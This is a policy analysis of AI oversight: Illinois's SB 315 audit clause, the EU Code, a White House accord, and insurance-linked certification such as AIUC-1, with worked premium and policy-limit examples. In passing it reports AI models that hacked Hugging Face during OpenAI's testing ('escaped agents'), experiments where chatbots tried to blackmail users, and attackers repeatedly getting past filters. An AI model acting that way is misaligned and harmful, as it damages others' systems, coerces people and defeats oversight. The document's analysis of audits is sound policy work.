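An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required an annual independent audit, but legislators dropped that requirement, and the final law relies on developers' own reports and on the state's new office. New York still requires more detail in the framework than Illinois does, so an auditor would have had more specific commitments to check.

An early version of the California bill SB 813, from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers would have had a strong reason to seek it, because it gave them a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Certifiers competing for clients might have relaxed their standards, and a mistaken certification would have weakened an injured person's case.

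The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state before doing audits required by state law, and would have let the public report auditors' misconduct. Illinois has no such register. A register helps officials notice when the same firm keeps approving companies that later cause harm, though it doesn't ensure that auditors are competent.

### Outside evaluation under the European Code

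The European Code of Practice provides for more direct examination of models than SB 315 does. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified, independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. The evaluators assess what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, regardless of what the developer promised in its framework. They could find that an attacker can get past a filter after a few dozen attempts, even if the framework requires only that the developer have a filter.

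The commitment has two main exceptions. A developer can go without outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no one qualified. The first exception avoids repeated work on minor releases, but it depends on a comparison like those Anthropic makes between its own models. The second is understandable because there are few evaluators in the field, though a developer may also deter them by offering little time or access.

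The evaluators do not have to judge whether the company kept its promises, so their work is usually an evaluation rather than an audit. However, the AI Act gives the European Commission powers that Illinois officials lack under SB 315. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million, a hundred times Illinois's highest penalty for a single violation.

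Testing a developer's models doesn't replace checking whether it follows its own rules. A developer whose current model tests well could still habitually ignore those rules, which would matter when it released the next one. Checking compliance doesn't replace testing either, because a developer could follow its rules perfectly and still sell a dangerous model.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary promise. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

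Each company is supposed to have controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work, and then an "independent external auditor or evaluator" checks them too. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

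Parts of the accord go further than Illinois's SB 315. The accord asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways, even if nobody dies and the damage is far below $1 billion. A check of those controls could therefore have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. SB 315 also doesn't require the auditor to report to the board, where directors might act on a finding that managers would prefer to ignore.

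On December 3, the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes a White House statement that the companies would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026". They promised that by the same date they would also form the internal team and announce how they would put technical controls in place. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, took part in the meeting.

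According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies have until January 31, 2027 to set minimum internal standards for the controls. They may hire their auditors a month before those standards exist. They also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date, when most auditors will have had little time to find problems.

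Stan notes that no date has been set for finishing the audits. Their scope has not been set either. To meet the deadline for hiring an external auditor, a company could engage one for a week to check that a single filter was switched on, or give one year-round access to every model.

The accord leaves the criteria mostly to the companies, which agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Desai points out that it does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" is also vague, because a company could satisfy it with either a test of a model's hacking skills or a review of how the whole company manages risk. Wheeler's *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) mainly criticizes the accord for leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

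The reported terms require a report to the board committee but none to the public. A customer might learn in January that a company has hired an auditor and never learn what the auditor found. The terms also set no penalty for missing a deadline or receiving a bad result. Trump called the accord morally binding. A company that falsely advertised a clean audit could still be liable under ordinary laws against deceptive claims, but one that quietly did very little probably would not be.

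The pledge may still be useful before Illinois's audits begin in 2028, because companies will have a year to learn what records an auditor needs and auditors can develop methods on real systems. If the six companies publish their auditors' names, terms and findings, outsiders will be able to judge how useful the pledge was.

SB 315 lets a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's requirements if Illinois officials approve it as a substitute. The federal rules must include incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the Act's. The accord is very unlikely to qualify, because Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

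### The case for and against compulsory audits

State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a supporter of SB 315, called it a bipartisan law for preventing a catastrophe while keeping AI's benefits for medicine and science, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Companies also have a commercial reason to accept outside checks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the accord was meant to give customers and the American public "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

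A large developer in Illinois that drops a critical auditor will have to find another one, whereas a developer that volunteers for reviews can simply stop having them. The legal requirement also makes careless companies pay for audits, so the expense no longer falls only on careful ones.

Opponents of state rules often object to a patchwork of different requirements, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern for companies trying to comply. The objection has some force against the audit clause, which only Illinois has, but much less against the rest of the Act, which largely copies California's. A yearly audit would not be a heavy financial burden either, since even $600,000 is at most 0.12 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue. Requiring the same of small companies would be much harder to justify, and Desai warns that expensive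 assurance could shut them out.

The pace of development is a more serious objection. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, and Illinois's annual audit is poorly suited to judging a particular model.

Trump objects to government rules as such and has said that AI companies should police themselves. A voluntary scheme can change faster than a statute when auditors discover a better method. But it gives the least protection against the companies that most need checking, because they can choose a narrow scope and keep the results private. Despite its serious gaps, Illinois's clause is the stronger of the two American arrangements because it bans mutual financial interests, requires publication and lets a public official sue.

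| | Illinois SB 315 | European Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The developer, subject to rules on competence and financial interests | The developer, from qualified independent evaluators | The company |
| Who pays | The developer; pay cannot depend on the result | Normally the developer | Terms left to the company |
| What the reviewer checks | Compliance with Section 10 and the developer's framework; internal controls | The model's systemic risks and safeguards | Whether the company's controls work |
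| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | A summary, only where necessary for systemic risk | No publication required |
| What follows a bad result | Recommendations; a possible lawsuit for up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Possible orders from the Commission, or fines under the AI Act | The board committee should see that the company fixes the problem; no penalty |

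## How audits tied to insurance differ from other audits

An insurance-linked audit affects business more directly than an Illinois audit, because its result determines whether an insurer will cover the audited company or product, at what price, and under what conditions. Insurers call this decision underwriting. A developer that fails an Illinois audit can keep selling its models on the same terms unless the attorney general sues.

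Most AI insurance covers products that companies build on models, such as customer-service bots. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, runs the best-documented scheme. It writes a standard for AI agents, tests agents against it and arranges insurance for the ones that pass.

### Four ways an insurer can be involved

An insurer can do its own assessment of an applicant. LawAI, a research institute, gives the example of cyber insurers, who examine a company's security extensively before accepting it as a client. The insurer chooses the questions and loses money if it misjudges the answers. But it usually keeps its findings private, so outsiders don't learn why it charged one company more than another.

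An insurer can also rely on another organization's certificate. In February 2026, insurers covered the voice agents of ElevenLabs, an AI company, based on AIUC's tests. The insurer doesn't have to hire its own AI testers, but any mistake in the tests carries over into the price it charges.

An insurer that inspects customers during the policy can catch problems that appear after the sale. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, traces the practice to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which sent people into homes to check them against its building rules. AIUC similarly retests certified agents every three months.

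Finally, an insurer can investigate after a customer makes a claim. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy after a ransomware attack on its customer, International Control Services. Travelers had found that the company used multi-factor authentication, a second identity check at login, much less widely than its application stated. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Such investigations give applicants a reason to answer truthfully, but the insurer discovers the weakness only after the damage.

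### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). AIUC co-founder Kvist was an early Anthropic employee, and his co-founder Rajiv Dattani was chief operating officer of METR. Their standard, AIUC-1, applies to AI agents, which are systems that can take actions, such as issuing a refund, without a person approving each one.

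The July 15, 2026 version has 51 requirements in six domains. AIUC attached it to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system.

| Domain | Requirements | Examples | Subjects of outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another; prevent leaks of personal data and passwords | None |
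| Security | 10 | Detect attempts to manipulate the agent; stop it from exceeding its authorised actions | Resistance to attacks |
| Safety | 12 | Test the agent before deployment; prevent harmful answers | Harmful answers; answers outside the agent's job; risks specific to the customer |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented answers; restrict unsafe use of tools | Invented answers; use of tools |
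| Accountability | 15 | Write plans for failures; assign someone to approve changes; keep logs | None |
| Society | 2 | Guard against help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | None |

The outside tests in the last column must take place at least every three months. For the other 45 requirements, companies mostly need policies, safeguards and records that an auditor can inspect.

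None of the requirements sets a maximum failure rate for an agent. Kvist told The Cognitive Revolution that much of the standard concerns disclosure, because a hospital and a shop can reasonably accept different risks. That makes sense for buyers who read the full report. A buyer who sees only the certificate knows that someone tested the agent for invented answers, but not how often it gave them.

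Some of AIUC-1's requirements are optional, including one to flag high-risk answers for human review and another to let people intervene in real time. A certified agent may therefore work without anyone watching it. AIUC-1 once had a separate requirement called "Share transparency reports", but in early 2026 AIUC merged it into an optional requirement to keep technical documents about major systems. A company can earn the certificate without publishing anything like the reports that California requires.

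The standard's two requirements on society come closest to the catastrophic risks in state law, but they are also among the easiest to meet. A company must "implement or document" guardrails against misuse, and no outside test has to confirm that they work. A firm that builds on another company's model could presumably document the guardrails its supplier already provides. Kvist said societal harms were the most contentious part of the standard, since a business buying a customer-service bot doesn't worry much about whether the bot could help someone attack a power grid.

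### Who writes the standard and who checks

AIUC writes the standard and updates it every quarter. Before the first version, AIUC's founders met more than 500 people from companies that use AI, including security chiefs and lawyers. AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick and two security organisations, MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, and a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders advises it, according to Schellman (2026).

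On February 3, 2026, Schellman became the first outside firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1. BSI offers a similar audit of a company's policies and controls, called the *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. A third firm, Sensiba, has provisional accreditation. AIUC accredits these firms itself, whereas independent accreditation bodies approve the certifiers for ISO 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI.

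Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describes the steps of an audit. The company and the auditor agree on which agent to examine and review how it is built. The auditor collects evidence about policies, security and monitoring, and the company fixes any gaps. Testers then attack the agent, and the company fixes the weaknesses they find. The auditor sends a report of all this evidence to AIUC, which decides whether to issue the certificate. Sensiba says the evidence includes the product's working code, settings and logs, so the auditor sees considerably more than the public can.

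The company that wants the certificate pays for it every year. Kvist put the price at five to six figures in dollars, depending on how much the product can do. AIUC's largest customer, with thousands of employees, needed only a few hours from its engineers or security staff, while its smallest, with two or three employees, needed a lot of help to put the safeguards in place.

Desai, who runs Schellman, has warned about evaluators that review controls they helped design. AIUC helps companies add missing safeguards and then tests them. Schellman collects evidence and also offers "certification guidance." Auditors normally explain requirements to clients, but an auditor who recommends a particular filter will find it awkward to report three months later that the filter does not work.

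### How the tests work

AIUC bases its tests on a database of failures. Some happened to companies, such as when Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. Others come from research, including experiments in which chatbots tried to blackmail a user. AIUC sorts these cases by kind of harm and method of attack, then writes scenarios meant to make the agent fail in the same ways.

The testing goes through several rounds. In the first, an agent may fail up to 25 percent of the time against certain kinds of attack, Kvist said. The company then adds safeguards, such as a filter that checks answers against source documents, and AIUC tests again. The failure rate often falls by 90 percent.

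A drop from 25 percent to 2.5 percent is a large improvement, particularly for customers who run into the weakness by accident while asking ordinary questions. It protects much less against someone who keeps trying, since 100 independent attempts would still have a 92 percent chance of at least one success.

Some of the improvement may also be specific to the test. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, cited research in which attackers got past every defence once they could adapt to it. A company that has fixed the failures AIUC found may still be vulnerable to an attack AIUC did not try. Kvist replied that testing has no clear stopping point, and that companies decide when to stop by weighing cost against confidence, as they do in cybersecurity. Each quarter AIUC adds new attacks from research and recent incidents.

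An agent can change a good deal in three months. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommended that banks reassess an agent after its model, instructions, tools or permissions change. AIUC-1 requires a company to record which changes need approval and who approved them, so an auditor can reconstruct what happened. A customer still has to find out whether the agent has changed since AIUC tested it. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

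Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". A vendor with ten agents can certify only the safest one and describe itself as certified. Readers can check which agent, tools and model versions the report covers.

### From test results to a price

The price of ordinary insurance depends on past claims. A car insurer knows how often drivers of a certain age crash and how much repairs cost. AI insurers have few such records, and by the time they collect enough, companies will have replaced the AI agents those records describe. Dattani said many businesses absorb small losses from AI without telling an insurer.

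AIUC offers test results as a substitute. Insurers already know roughly what a data leak or a lawsuit costs, Dattani said, so they can combine those figures with how often and how badly an agent failed in testing. The calculation might look like this:

expected claims = conversations × failure rate × share of failures that lead to a claim × average cost of a claim

Suppose, using invented figures, that a furniture shop's voice agent handles a million calls a year and gives a wrong answer about refunds in 0.2 percent of them. If one wrong answer in 100 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $5,000, the shop's insurer can expect 20 claims a year, costing $100,000 in total. It would charge that amount plus something for its expenses, profit and uncertainty. If the shop fixed 90 percent of the failures, the expected cost would fall to $10,000, and the insurer could charge much less.

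Testing mainly helps estimate the failure rate, and that estimate is uncertain. Testers who try to trick an agent will see more failures than ordinary callers would, but they may miss the odd requests that real callers make. Nobody yet has much evidence about the share of failures that lead to claims. The formula also gives only an average. If an update to the underlying model makes the agent misquote the refund policy to every caller for a day, the insurer could face thousands of claims at once, and other clients that use the same model could file claims too.

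AIUC says the cost and availability of insurance are "tied directly to audit results", according to Reinsurance News. It hasn't published how many failures would raise a premium, or by how much. The adviser Mark Neely argues in *AIUC $40m* (2026) that with this kind of insurance "the premium becomes the audit". But an outsider would learn more from the test report than from the premium, which is a single number and usually private. A high premium could reflect poor safeguards, a large number of calls or just a cautious insurer.

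Dattani also described a policy that would pay a fixed sum, such as $1 million, if the agent did something the parties had agreed in advance to count as a failure. The customer would not have to wait for a court to decide who was liable, but a narrow definition of failure would let the insurer refuse to pay for an unexpected kind of mistake.

### The ElevenLabs policy

ElevenLabs (2026) announced on February 11 that it was the first company with an AIUC-1-backed insurance policy for AI voice agents. Its customers have used its platform to build more than three million agents, which answer support calls, make sales and schedule appointments.

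AIUC ran 5,835 tests on ElevenLabs' agents in 14 categories of risk. ElevenLabs wrote that the tests confirmed the agents' "robustness for enterprise deployment", but it did not list the categories or give failure rates for the first or last round. Readers therefore know how much testing AIUC did but can't tell whether the agents failed five tests or 500.

ElevenLabs did not name an outside auditor. Schellman had become the first authorised auditor only eight days earlier, and AIUC's founders had said in their November 2025 interview that they checked clients' code and policies themselves. AIUC may therefore have done the whole assessment. If so, the first insured product had fewer independent checks than companies certified under the current arrangement.

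The results then went to insurers, whom neither company named. Kvist said in the announcement that the insurers were confident enough in the certification to cover companies that earn it. ElevenLabs gave one example of an insured risk, an agent giving a customer incorrect information. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist, describes the policy as covering financial loss from invented answers and data leaks.

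ElevenLabs did not disclose the policy's limit, price, exclusions or deductible. AIUC has claimed its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, but that figure dates from AIUC's launch and may not apply to ElevenLabs.

It is also unclear who benefits from the policy. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the policy can cover the actions of agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. Yet ElevenLabs invites those customers to have their own agents certified and says that an agent built on its platform is "up to 75% of the way" to certification. One customer finished the process in four weeks for an agent that answers questions about property.

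The remaining quarter may contain much of the risk. A property company writes its own instructions for the agent, connects it to its own records and decides whether it can book a viewing or accept a deposit. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that assessing the underlying model alone cannot show whether a particular deployment has suitable controls. The same reasoning applies to voice platforms, so a shop that uses ElevenLabs should ask whether the policy covers its own agent, and whether the insurer would pay the shop, its callers or only ElevenLabs.

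Suppose the furniture shop's agent promises 3,000 callers refunds that the shop does not owe, and the shop files a claim. The insurer would probably want recordings of the calls, the instructions the shop had given the agent, and proof that the certified safeguards were switched on. AIUC-1 requires companies to keep logs of an agent's activity, which would help the insurer investigate. If the shop had turned off a filter to make the agent answer faster, the outcome of the claim would depend on policy conditions that outsiders have not seen.

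### Other insurers and AI exclusions

Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI insurance through insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses how well a model performs before the policy starts, and the policy can pay for losses if performance later falls far enough below that level. For example, it could pay for losses caused by a chatbot whose answers were 95 percent correct at the start and 85 percent correct later.

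Armilla's assessment therefore measures the baseline for judging a future claim, whereas AIUC's certificate records that an agent has met a list of requirements. Armilla's method gives the insurer a clear number to check. But if a chatbot was wrong 15 percent of the time when it was assessed and still is, it has not deteriorated, so its owner might have no claim under this kind of policy even if its mistakes were expensive.

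More companies are entering the market. In November 2026, Cowbell launched a separate AI agent policy for small and medium-sized businesses. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* that it covers situations outside ordinary cyber and general liability insurance. Four Stanford classmates founded another start-up, Harbor, to insure agents, according to Sellers (2026) in *The risk-averse skydiver building insurance for AI agents*.

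These companies are partly responding to a gap in policies written before AI agents existed, most of which do not mention AI. A business whose chatbot gives out private data may have cyber insurance but not know whether it applies. Dattani compared this with the early 2000s, when insurers and customers spent years suing each other over whether ordinary policies covered computer failures. Disputes about AI agents may already be forming, according to *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026).

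Some insurers have removed the doubt by excluding AI. ISO, an American organisation that writes standard policy wording, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as libel when they arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

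For example, a caller might burn himself after a shop's voice agent gives him the wrong instructions for a heater. Under an older policy with no AI exclusion, the shop could argue that this was an ordinary injury, whether a person or a machine gave the advice. If the policy included ISO's broadest AI exclusion, the shop would probably have to pay the caller itself unless it had bought separate AI cover.

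An insurer that excludes AI does not need to learn anything about the product, so exclusions do not directly produce audits. They do give businesses a reason to seek specialist cover from a company that tests AI products. Insurers may also keep the cover but change the terms. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports a warning from the insurance broker Lockton that agents which make transactions on their own could lead insurers to underwrite and price policies differently, because human checks become less effective.

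### Insurable losses and safety

An insurer wants to know what claims it may have to pay, which is a narrower question than whether a system is safe. A chatbot that makes lonely users more isolated may harm them for years without anyone bringing a claim. If a criminal uses an AI system to write scam messages, the victims may never discover which product he used. An insurer can reasonably give such harms little weight when setting premiums, however serious they are.

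An insurer also cares about some things that have little to do with safety. AIUC-1 requires safeguards against copyright and trademark infringement because companies sue over it. A vendor can also make itself cheaper to insure without changing its product, for instance by rewriting its contracts so that customers cannot recover much when the agent makes a mistake. This would lower the insurer's expected claims but leave the customers worse off.

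Frontier models add a problem of scale. Kvist and Dattani started with companies that build applications, which make more specific promises than model developers do and often lack the money to honour a large guarantee. A customer-service company may promise to resolve a certain share of requests, while users of a general chatbot get no comparable promise. Applications' small, frequent failures also give insurers data. The founders want to work up from insuring losses in the millions of dollars to losses in the tens of billions, and eventually to assess models and data centres too.

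AIUC advertises coverage of up to $50 million, a twentieth of the $1 billion in damage that counts as a catastrophe under California and Illinois law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the range for AI policies at $9 million to $50 million. An insurer with at most $50 million at stake has little financial reason to investigate whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. An AIUC-1 certificate for a coding agent is therefore weak evidence about the catastrophic risks of the agent's underlying model.

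The table compares insurance-linked audits with three alternatives. SOC 2 is a common report on how well a service company protects its customers' data, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants governs it. AIUC's founders use SOC 2 as a model for how businesses might come to expect AIUC-1. METR's reviews are the table's example of research audits.

| | Insurance-linked: AIUC-1 | Statutory: Illinois SB 315 | SOC 2 | Research: METR's reviews |
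|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | The company that wants a certificate or cover | The developer | The service company | None that pays; the developer grants access |
| Question | Does the agent meet the standard, and what might its failures cost? | Has the developer complied with the Act and its own framework? | Do the company's general controls protect customers? | Is the developer's argument about a risk sound? |
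| Criteria | AIUC-1, and the insurer's own conditions | Section 10 of the Act | The accountants' institute's criteria | Chosen for each review |
| Loss to the checker if wrong | AIUC earns less when insurers lose money; outside auditors mainly risk their reputation | Mainly reputation; the Act sets no penalty for careless auditors | Mainly reputation and future clients | Reputation and future access |
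| Who sees the result | AIUC, insurers, and customers to whom the company shows it | The public, with redactions | Normally customers who ask for it | The public, with redactions |
| Consequence of failure | No certificate; dearer cover or none | A possible lawsuit | Critical findings that may put customers off | Public criticism |

The insurance-linked audit affects companies the fastest of the four, because a company that fails may lose a sale within weeks. It also gives the public very little information. A developer in Illinois has to publish even a critical audit, but a company that fails AIUC's tests can keep the result private and sell its agent to customers who do not ask for a certificate.

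AIUC-1 applies the same list of requirements to every company, so a vendor cannot lower the standard for itself the way an Illinois developer can by weakening its own framework. But the vendor still chooses which agent is audited and who audits it, and without a published failure rate, two certified agents may be very different.

### One company with several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and earns money from the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Each role gives it a reason to want more companies to pass. Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who argues that the arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step.

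Zeltser compares AIUC-1 with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debts they rated and gave many bad investments high ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Labenz pointed out in his interview that competition made that problem worse, because a company unhappy with one agency's rating could go to another. AIUC-1 has a similar weakness, since the vendor picks its auditor and may prefer one that promises a quick and easy process.

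Kvist answers that rating agencies did not share the losses when their ratings were wrong, whereas AIUC will. Dattani explained that AIUC would work as a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers carry the risk, but they pay AIUC according to how much profit the policies make. If AIUC certifies bad AI agents and claims are high, it earns much less or nothing, and the insurers may stop working with it.

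There is also a reasonable case for keeping these roles together, because a company that sees both the tests and the claims can learn which tests predict expensive failures and add a requirement when a new kind of claim appears. Kvist gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded after electricity began causing house fires. Its standards drew on the insurers' knowledge of what was going wrong.

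AIUC's answer is only partly convincing. It applies to agents that are both certified and insured, but companies can buy the certificate alone, in which case AIUC collects its fee and faces no insurance claims if the agent fails. Even when a client is insured, AIUC receives the certification fee in the first year, while a lawsuit over a bad answer may take several years to finish. AIUC has not published how its income divides between certificates and insurance, so outsiders cannot tell how strong the incentive is. As far as public descriptions show, the outside auditors do not share in the insurance profits or losses.

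AIUC's connections to Anthropic could create another conflict of interest. One of Anthropic's founders invested in AIUC, Kvist used to work at Anthropic, and AIUC's founders said that Anthropic's deputy security chief was closely involved in shaping the standard. These people know the subject well. Their connections matter little while AIUC certifies customer-service bots, but would matter much more if it began certifying frontier models, as it hopes to, and had to judge Anthropic against its competitors.

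AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest. It told the Financial Stability Board that certificates should never replace a bank's own judgement, and warned that relying on a few assurance providers could create "correlated false confidence". It also listed what an outside assessment should disclose, including its scope, methods, findings, limitations and conditions for renewal, and the assessor's competence, independence and conflicts of interest. ElevenLabs' announcement gave the number of tests and described the method in general terms, but did not give the findings or limitations. A business considering an AIUC-1 certificate as evidence could use AIUC's list to decide what to ask for before it signs a contract.

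## Whether an insurer's stake makes an audit stricter

AIUC defends its several roles by pointing out that it earns less when the agents it certifies cause expensive claims. Supporters of AI insurance apply the same reasoning to frontier developers. Their argument has four premises:

- developers that choose their own auditors tend to choose lenient ones;
- an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk;
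- an insurer can measure the risk from an AI developer;
- an insurer can make the developer act on what it finds.

If all four are true, an audit that an insurer carries out or commissions should be stricter than one the developer commissions for itself. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of audit at a frontier developer, so the evidence comes mainly from other industries, especially cyber insurance and nuclear power.

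### Weil's case for compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). He was responding to plans for "independent verification organizations", private firms that a government would license to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that reached the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire one. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot program in which the state may approve up to five.

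Under these schemes the developer would usually pick and pay its verifier, which gives the verifier the same temptation to be lenient as in Illinois. Governments could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers. Weil replies that officials who knew enough to spot leniency could do much of the checking themselves.

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, which pays the damages a company owes to people it has harmed. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Insurers would assess the developers, using their own specialists or an outside firm that answered to them. Each policy would cover the whole company for a year, and a big change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights, would lead to a new assessment.

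Weil's favourite precedent is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. American car insurers fund it, and it rates cars on features such as how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. The insurers want accurate ratings because they pay for the accidents. But carmakers do not choose or pay the institute, whereas under Weil's proposal an AI developer would still choose its insurer.

### Developers would choose their insurers too

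There is good evidence that outside reviews are weaker when companies choose their reviewers. Credit rating agencies competed for business from the companies they rated. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors reported more accurately when factories could no longer choose and pay them.

Insurers face similar pressure. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) found that many cyber insurers kept using questionnaires, although better methods existed, because clients and brokers disliked intrusive assessments and could take their business elsewhere.

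Weil and AIUC both argue that an insurer pays for its own mistakes. This incentive works well when claims arrive quickly. It works less well for rare disasters, as Cristian Trout acknowledges in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Trout now works for AIUC, but he did this research before joining and AIUC did not fund it. He notes that insurers entering a new market may deliberately charge too little to win customers and collect data on losses. If claims take decades to appear, as they did with asbestos, the underwriter who sold the policy may have left long before.

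### How a policy limit shrinks the insurer's stake

An insurer's possible loss also stops at the policy limit, the most it will pay. In an invented example, a developer's model has a 4 percent chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss, and a safety control would cut that chance to 2 percent. The control would reduce expected harm from $40 million a year to $20 million, so it is worth having at any price below $20 million a year.

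The insurer's benefit is smaller:

insurer's yearly saving = fall in the chance of a loss × the loss or the policy limit, whichever is smaller

With a $50 million limit, the insurer saves 2 percent of that, or $1 million a year. If the control costs $6 million a year, the insurer cannot afford a premium discount large enough to pay for it.

| Policy limit | Expected claims without the control | Expected claims with it | Insurer's saving | Fall in expected harm |
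|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million | $20 million |
| $500 million | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $1 billion | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |

The developer may have its own reasons to buy the control if it has enough to lose. If it could pay the remaining $950 million itself, the control would save it $19 million a year in expected damages, and it would not need an insurer's encouragement. If it had only $200 million, it would save $4 million in expected damages and $1 million from the discount, which together are less than the control costs. The victims would bear the rest of the loss. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because it cannot pay what a court might order.

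Raising the limit to $500 million corrects the insurer's incentive in this example, because the insurer could offer a $6 million discount and still be better off. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give a disproportionate share of their attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million.

But a higher limit also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Suppose the rich developer buys $1 billion of cover at a price that depends only on its revenue. The control no longer saves the developer money, so the developer has no financial reason to pay for it unless the insurer insists. Insurers usually respond with deductibles, which make the client pay the first part of any loss. A $400 million deductible would give the developer an expected saving of $8 million from the control, enough to justify it, and would reduce the insurer's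 expected saving to $12 million.

Weil accepts that private insurance cannot solve the problem for the largest disasters, because an insurer facing a loss far beyond what it could pay has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He therefore wants a law that would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, with public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. He also argues that many precautions against moderate losses, such as isolating models during tests and protecting weights from theft, reduce catastrophic risk as well. That is plausible for accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but less so for help with biological weapons, which an insurer could exclude from coverage.

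### Liability comes before insurance

The example assumes that the developer must pay for the harm. A liability insurer owes only what its client legally owes, plus the cost of defending the client. If courts would hold the developer responsible in one case out of four, the control would save the insurer with the $50 million limit only $250,000 a year, although the expected harm would be the same.

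California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is an early test of what developers owe. A victory for the state might cost an insurer little directly, because Section 533.5 of California's Insurance Code bars insurers from paying penalties or restitution in unfair-competition cases brought by the attorney general. The ruling would matter to insurers mainly because of the claims that might follow. If a court finds OpenAI's testing unlawful, the next company to be hacked by escaped agents will have a stronger case for damages, and insurers will have more reason to ask how developers isolate their experimental models. If OpenAI wins, an insurer could reasonably expect fewer claims from such attacks, even if the attacks were just as likely.

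Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI has ten counts, including two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. A ruling that ChatGPT is a product could make it easier for injured people to recover damages for a defect without proving that OpenAI was careless.

Carelessness may be hard to prove when nobody can explain why a model acted as it did. Many legal scholars therefore favour strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was at fault. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that the usual argument is biased towards strict liability because it overlooks some effects of expanding it. Insurers might, for example, refuse to cover a risk they could not price. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the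 European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

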